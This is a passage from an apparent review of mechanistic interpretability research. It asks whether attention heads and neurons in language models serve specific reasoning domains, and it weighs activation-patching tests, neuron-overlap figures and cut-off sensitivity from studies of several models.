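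| Compare the circuits with those of unrelated tasks | Much less overlap | About as much overlap |

The second test is the most direct. Suppose the model is continuing "5, 6, 7", and a researcher replaces the shared heads' activity with their activity from "January, February, March". If the heads represent position in a sequence, the model should output "4" instead of "8", because March is the third month and 4 follows 3. There would be no reason to expect "4" from heads that only keep the model running.

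Two tasks can still appear to share a mechanism only because they share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some attention heads affected the answers to both a symbolic task and an ordinary-language task. Both tasks required a yes or no, so the result doesn't show whether they share a way of combining evidence or only a way of producing the answer. The months example is less open to this problem because its two tasks normally have different answers.

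Both explanations can also be true. Copying a word from the prompt is an algorithm, and a very large number of tasks may need it. The heads that copy the word would then fail the first test even though the tasks share an operation. The distinction matters less for a selectivity claim, because a part that serves many tasks is not specific to one under either explanation.

### Separate groups of neurons in larger models

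The neuron results from small models could reflect the six tasks chosen. Han and colleagues ran ablation tests on 46 tasks and much larger models. They also measured how much the tasks' top 0.1% of neurons overlap. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

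Similar wording explains some of this, but probably not all. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts recovered the domains much less well. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, though the effect was weakest under the similarity measure best suited to comparing whole sentences.

The prompts' layout is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples. If layout matters, those three social tasks should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other six do.

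The same analysis of GPT-2 Small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning ones, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This supports the view that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks. However, GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a question, so there was little successful reasoning for the attribution method to trace.

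The causal tests are convincing about the pattern but less so about its size. The main tests replaced each neuron's activity with its value on a version of the prompt that had a different answer, which pushes the model towards that answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, doing this to neurons from one formal task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2 points. The accuracy loss in other domains also shrank, from 2.7 points to 0.7, so the neurons remained selective, but the models depended on them less than the main results suggest. The result for social reasoning was weaker than for the other domains and was not statistically significant in the main tests.

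The 0.1% cut-off strongly affects how separate the domains look. The overlap figures below are averages over all six models, and the accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
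| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

As the lists grow from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them falls from 5.4 to 1.4, and the same ratio for accuracy lost falls from 12.9 to 2.6. The difference remains statistically significant at every cut-off, so it is not an artefact of choosing 0.1%.

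Han and colleagues note that longer lists overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the change, because two random lists of 5% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of only 2.6%. They also suggest that the neurons with the highest attribution are the most selective and that those further down the ranking serve more domains, which is a more likely explanation. If so, a short list describes the top neurons accurately but makes the full set of neurons behind a task look more specialised than it is.

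These lists also don't show whether the same neurons matter on every prompt. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attribution over all of a task's prompts, so a neuron with a very large effect on only a few prompts could make the list. Li and Subramani required neurons to recur on at least half of the prompts. Reporting presence rates for the top 0.1% would show whether the neurons that separate the domains in these larger models also recur across prompts within a task.
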